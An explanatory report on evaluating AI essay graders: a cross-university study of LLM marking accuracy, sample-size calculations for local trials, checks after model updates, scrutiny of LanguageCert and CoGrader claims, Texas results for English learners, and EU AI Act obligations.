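Williamson and colleagues did not consider agreement sufficient. They also ask whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, whether scores relate sensibly to independent measures and generalize across tasks, and how they affect the population and its subgroups. Their specific guidelines are for high-stakes tests in which a machine complements human scoring. The ACT, a US college admissions exam, is one such test. Its engine has supplied one of the two rater scores for some essays since October 2022, according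 to *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026). The limits were not written for a school that wants a chatbot to supply the only score.

### Three universities, three results

Corsi and colleagues (October 2026) show how much agreement can change even within one subject and country. They studied 761 undergraduate psychology assignments from three universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose one prompt for each model, then kept that prompt for all three universities, changing only local details such as the institution's name. The table gives each model's QWK with the official marks on the remaining assignments.

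| University | Assignments | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.609 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.378 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.282 | 0.334 | 0.318 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three models at Cambridge but the worst at the other two universities, so either of those universities would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the Cambridge results. No model reached a correlation of 0.70 with the official marks at any university. Human markers might not have reached it either, but this couldn't be checked because each assignment had only one official mark. Earlier studies of comparable marking found correlations between markers of 0.47 to 0.93.

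Averaging the three models' marks gave a mean absolute error of 8.3 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Different mixes of strong and weak students explain little of this 3.1-mark gap, which would have shrunk by only about 0.4 marks if both universities had awarded the same mix of grades. Even among assignments that people had marked in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. A university therefore cannot apply another's error rates for each grade band to its own students. Some of the difference may come from less consistent human marking at Manchester Metropolitan, which the study could not measure.

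The best prompt was also hard to predict. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with every model. Including the full marking rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks overall, but the prompt that worked best for Gemini at Cambridge included it. Prompts that did well at one university did not reliably do well at another. This could be partly chance, since Cambridge and Nottingham had only 27 and 32 assignments. A school that tries many prompts on a few dozen essays will probably find one that looks good by luck, so it needs a second set of essays to measure that prompt's error.

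The models also seem to reward longer, more complex sentences, which predicted a higher machine mark but had no detectable relationship with the human mark. This is a correlation, but it is a reason for concern about moving a grader from native speakers to people who write simpler sentences in a second language.

As Corsi and colleagues conclude, validating a grader elsewhere doesn't justify using it locally, but it can show which problems are likely. All three models compressed the range of marks at all three universities, so a fourth university should expect the same and check for it first.

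### What a model update does to earlier evidence

Companies often replace models and can change a model's behaviour without telling users. Corsi and colleagues tested the versions available in March 2026 and recommend repeating local checks whenever the model changes. The best prompt differed for each model they tested, so an update can also change which prompt works best.

A school can make this check much cheaper by keeping a set of essays with human scores and running every new version on it. With the same essays, the human scores cancel out of the change in mean signed error:

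change in mean signed error = mean of (new machine score − old machine score)

The school can therefore detect a shift in generosity even on essays that nobody has marked. If the differences between the old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, estimating the average shift to within 0.1 of a point takes 62 essays. The school should estimate the shift separately for each group, because an update could raise one group's scores and lower another's.

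The school still needs human scores to find out whether the new version is more accurate. It should also keep the essays private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and replace some each year as its pupils and tasks change.

Texas retrains its scoring engine during the testing period and measures the new version's accuracy on answers held back from training. Few schools have enough human-scored work to do that.

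### How many essays a trial needs

The number of essays depends on how precisely the school needs to know the average error. For a 95% confidence interval:

essays needed = (1.96 × standard deviation of the signed error / margin)²

If the signed error has a standard deviation of 0.7, estimating its average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 0.7 / 0.1)², or 189 essays. Comparing two groups equally precisely takes twice as many essays from each, because both averages are uncertain.

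The next table shows how quickly the numbers fall as the margin widens. The third column assumes that 11% of writers are in the low band, as in TOEFL11, and that the school picks essays at random.

| Margin, in points | Essays from one group | Random essays needed to get that many from the low band | Essays from each of two groups, to compare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 189 | about 1,720 | 377 |
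| 0.2 | 48 | about 440 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 21 | about 190 | 42 |

Few schools can pay people to score 1,720 essays, so it makes sense to look for likely weak writers using earlier test results or teachers' judgements. Choosing them by the grader's own scores would miss the weak writers it overrates.

A school with only 50 English learners can't collect essays from 189 of them, but scoring one essay from each would give a margin of about 0.19, which is small enough to find a serious problem. More essays by the same 50 pupils would help less than essays by new pupils, because a grader may repeat the same mistake on every essay by one pupil. The essays should also cover several tasks, since 189 answers to one question show little about how accurately the grader would score answers to another.

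The school should decide in advance how large an average error it can accept, and approve the grader only if the whole confidence interval is within that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2 of a point and the trial has 189 essays. If the estimated error is +0.05, the grader passes, because the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. If the estimate is +0.15, it fails, because the true error could be as high as 0.25. Finding "no significant difference" between groups is much weaker evidence, because a trial with very few essays can easily miss a real difference.

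If a school uses a grader to decide who passes, it needs to know how many people the grader wrongly fails, which an average doesn't show. If the grader fails about 20% of writers who deserve to pass, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes 246 such writers. A small trial can miss rare serious errors. If it finds none in 60 essays, the true rate could still be about 5%.

### Two providers' claims

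*Operational validation evidence for the LanguageCert automated writing scoring system Phase 1* (December 2025) is LanguageCert's own account of its grader, which combines a fine-tuned BERT model with measured features of the text. For 2,394 people who each completed two writing tasks, machine and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 on both tasks. About 1.5% of scripts had a discrepancy large enough to breach the company's quality limits.

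These results are good evidence that the grader puts most test-takers in roughly the right order. They are weaker evidence about the weakest writers, because most test-takers were between B1 and C1 and the developers excluded scripts with fewer than 85 different words from the training data. The quality limits were breached on about 36 scripts per task. That would be a small problem if those scripts were spread evenly, but a large one if most came from a single group.

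The published figures also suggest that the machine compresses scores. On the first task, human scores ran from 1 to 32, with a mean of 18.10 and a standard deviation of 6.24. Machine scores ran from 4 to 28, with a mean of 17.65 and a standard deviation of 5.37. If machine scores rise linearly with human scores, and the ordinary correlation is also 0.87, a script with a human score of 6 would get about 8.6 from the machine on average. Noise in the human scores could explain some of that difference. If their reliability is 0.9, a perfect grader would give such scripts 7.2 on average, so LanguageCert's grader would still score them about 1.4 points too high.

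The study has no results for subgroups. LanguageCert plans to compare the machine with several independent raters in a second phase and to examine fairness in a third. It warns readers not to treat the first phase as a complete validation. A university can reasonably take the study as support for further testing, but it should ask for the fairness results before relying on machine scores alone for applicants with different first languages.

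CoGrader, a company that sells an AI grader to teachers, reports testing it on 1,764 answers from STAAR, the Texas state tests, in the press release *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (EdTech Chronicle, 2026). The grader came within one point of the official score on 98.3% of the answers (99.7% of short answers and 96.0% of essays) and matched it exactly on 80.4%.

Those percentages imply that about 62% of the answers were short. Short answers get a score from 0 to 2, according to CoGrader's *AI STAAR SCR Grader*, so a program that gave them all a 1 without reading them would always be within one point. The 99.7% is therefore not evidence of accuracy, but it raises the headline figure.

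The exact agreement is more informative, but it may be too high because of how the answers were chosen. The answers came from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how approved answers become the examples that human scorers study and practise on. Such answers are probably clearer examples of their score than ordinary pupils' work. CoGrader compares its 80.4% with exact agreement of 63% to 75% between two human raters, but that comparison is fair only if the human raters scored equally clear answers.

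CoGrader also puts the state's scoring guides in the grader's prompt. In its press release, the company does not explain whether or how it kept test answers out of that material. Because the guides are public, they may also have been in the underlying language model's training data. A test on new answers, scored by people who cannot see CoGrader's scores, would remove both doubts.

The press release gives no results for English learners, weak writers or individual grades, although the answers range from grade 3 to high school. CoGrader also offers to score short answers in Spanish but gives no separate figure for them. The claim therefore can't be used to judge how well the grader works for any of these pupils.

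### Texas results for English learners

Texas has published the kind of results the two companies have not, though for a different engine. EdSurge's *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?* (2024) raised the question of fairness to English learners, who make up about 20% of the state's public school pupils. The Texas Education Agency later reported how well the engine performed on a random sample of spring 2024 answers that people also scored. About 217,000 of the answers came from English learners, whom Texas calls emergent bilingual pupils.

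The table shows these pupils' results, averaged over the tests from grade 3 to English II. A positive figure in the last column means the engine's score was higher than the final human score.

| Type of answer | Exact agreement between two people | Exact agreement, engine and final human score | QWK, engine and final human score | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
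| Short, 0 to 1 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Short, 0 to 2 | 75.6% | 78.4% | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Essay conventions, 0 to 4 | – | 60.0% | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| Essay ideas, 0 to 6 | – | 57.3% | 0.87 | +0.04 |

These figures are reassuring. Every question passed the agency's test for English learners except one of the eight two-point questions. The agency applied the 0.15 limit to groups instead of the stricter 0.10, but the averages are well within both. The engine also compresses scores little. Across all pupils, the standard deviation of its scores for ideas was between 93% and 103% of that of the human scores on every essay question.

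The engine's exact agreement on ideas was higher for English learners (57.3%) than for white pupils (50.8%), perhaps because more of the English learners' essays got a zero, which is easy to agree on. The agency did not break English learners' results down by score, so the results don't rule out that the engine is too generous to some of them and too harsh on others.

The accuracy figures also leave out essays that the engine rejected automatically. In grade 3, it rejected 15.7% of all essays, mostly for having eight words or fewer or for being copied from the reading passage. All of these got a zero with no human check. Many probably deserved it, but the figures don't cover some of the weakest writers.

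English learners may be missing from the sample more often than other pupils. In grade 9, they wrote 26.8% of the two-point short answers in the sample but only 24.0% of the essays. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported early in the testing period that answers with words in another language would go to a person. Many answers with unfamiliar words did, but an answer written mainly in Spanish got an automatic zero.

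This evidence supports using the Texas engine on those questions when people rescore more than a quarter of the answers. It does not apply to CoGrader or a chatbot, even for the same pupils.

### How the stakes change the decision

The same error can be tolerable in practice work but unacceptable in an exam. For example, a grader whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points might be accurate on average for first-language writers but 0.3 of a point too harsh on second-language writers.

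In an exam with a pass mark of 3, the grader would wrongly fail about 24% of first-language writers and 39% of second-language writers whose essays are worth 3.5. Even 24% is far too high for an exam that decides whether someone can graduate, so correcting the unfair difference between the groups would not make this grader fit to decide alone who passes.

Suppose a class uses the grader on eight practice essays over a year. Random errors would mostly cancel out, typically shifting a pupil's average score by only about 0.25. The bias would not cancel out, so a second-language writer would still average 0.3 too low and might conclude that the extra work wasn't helping. A good deal of random error is therefore tolerable when the grader is used for practice, but a steady bias against one group still matters.

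A teacher who has time to check the grader's scores can correct some of its mistakes. CoGrader advertises that its tool cuts marking from about five minutes per essay to two or three, with the teacher reviewing every score. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues warn in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A quick review may miss errors that the teacher would have avoided by marking from scratch.

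The effect of a grading error also depends on how much the answer counts toward the total. Casabianca and colleagues studied an English test that helps schools decide whether a pupil needs language support. One writing answer was worth 2 of the 43 points in the combined reading and writing sections, so a half-point error on it changes the total by about 1% of the scale. The same error on a six-point essay that makes up the whole test could change the result.

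| Use | Error to worry about most | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback that a teacher reviews | A steady bias against one group | A few dozen local essays from each main group |
| Choosing who gets extra teaching | Weak writers scored too high | The share of weak writers the grader misses |
| Setting a pass mark | Wrong results near the mark | Error rates near the mark for each group, plus human scoring of close cases |
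| Comparing schools or districts | Bias that differs between groups | Average error for each group, to within a small margin |

Schools can also change how they use a grader after approving it. CoGrader's *STAAR TEKS Grading* describes a tool for practice work that districts can also use to project their schools' state accountability ratings. Evidence that supports using the tool for feedback to pupils does not show that these projections are accurate.

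### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the decision is also a legal one. The AI Act of 2024 classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or assess what level of education a person should receive. This includes systems that evaluate outcomes to steer someone's learning, so calling a grader a practice tool does not automatically exempt it. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, that do not pose a significant risk.

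The provider of a high-risk grader must manage the grader's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the grader will be used. Where appropriate, the instructions must include how well it performs for specific groups. A single figure for everyone, like the one CoGrader claims, would be a poor basis for meeting that duty.

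A school or university that uses such a grader must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell students that it is in use. Public institutions must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. None of these duties sets a minimum QWK or a maximum error for a group, so an institution could comply with the law and still use a grader that is too inaccurate for a particular class.

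The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Providers and schools should check the current text of the Act for the date in force.
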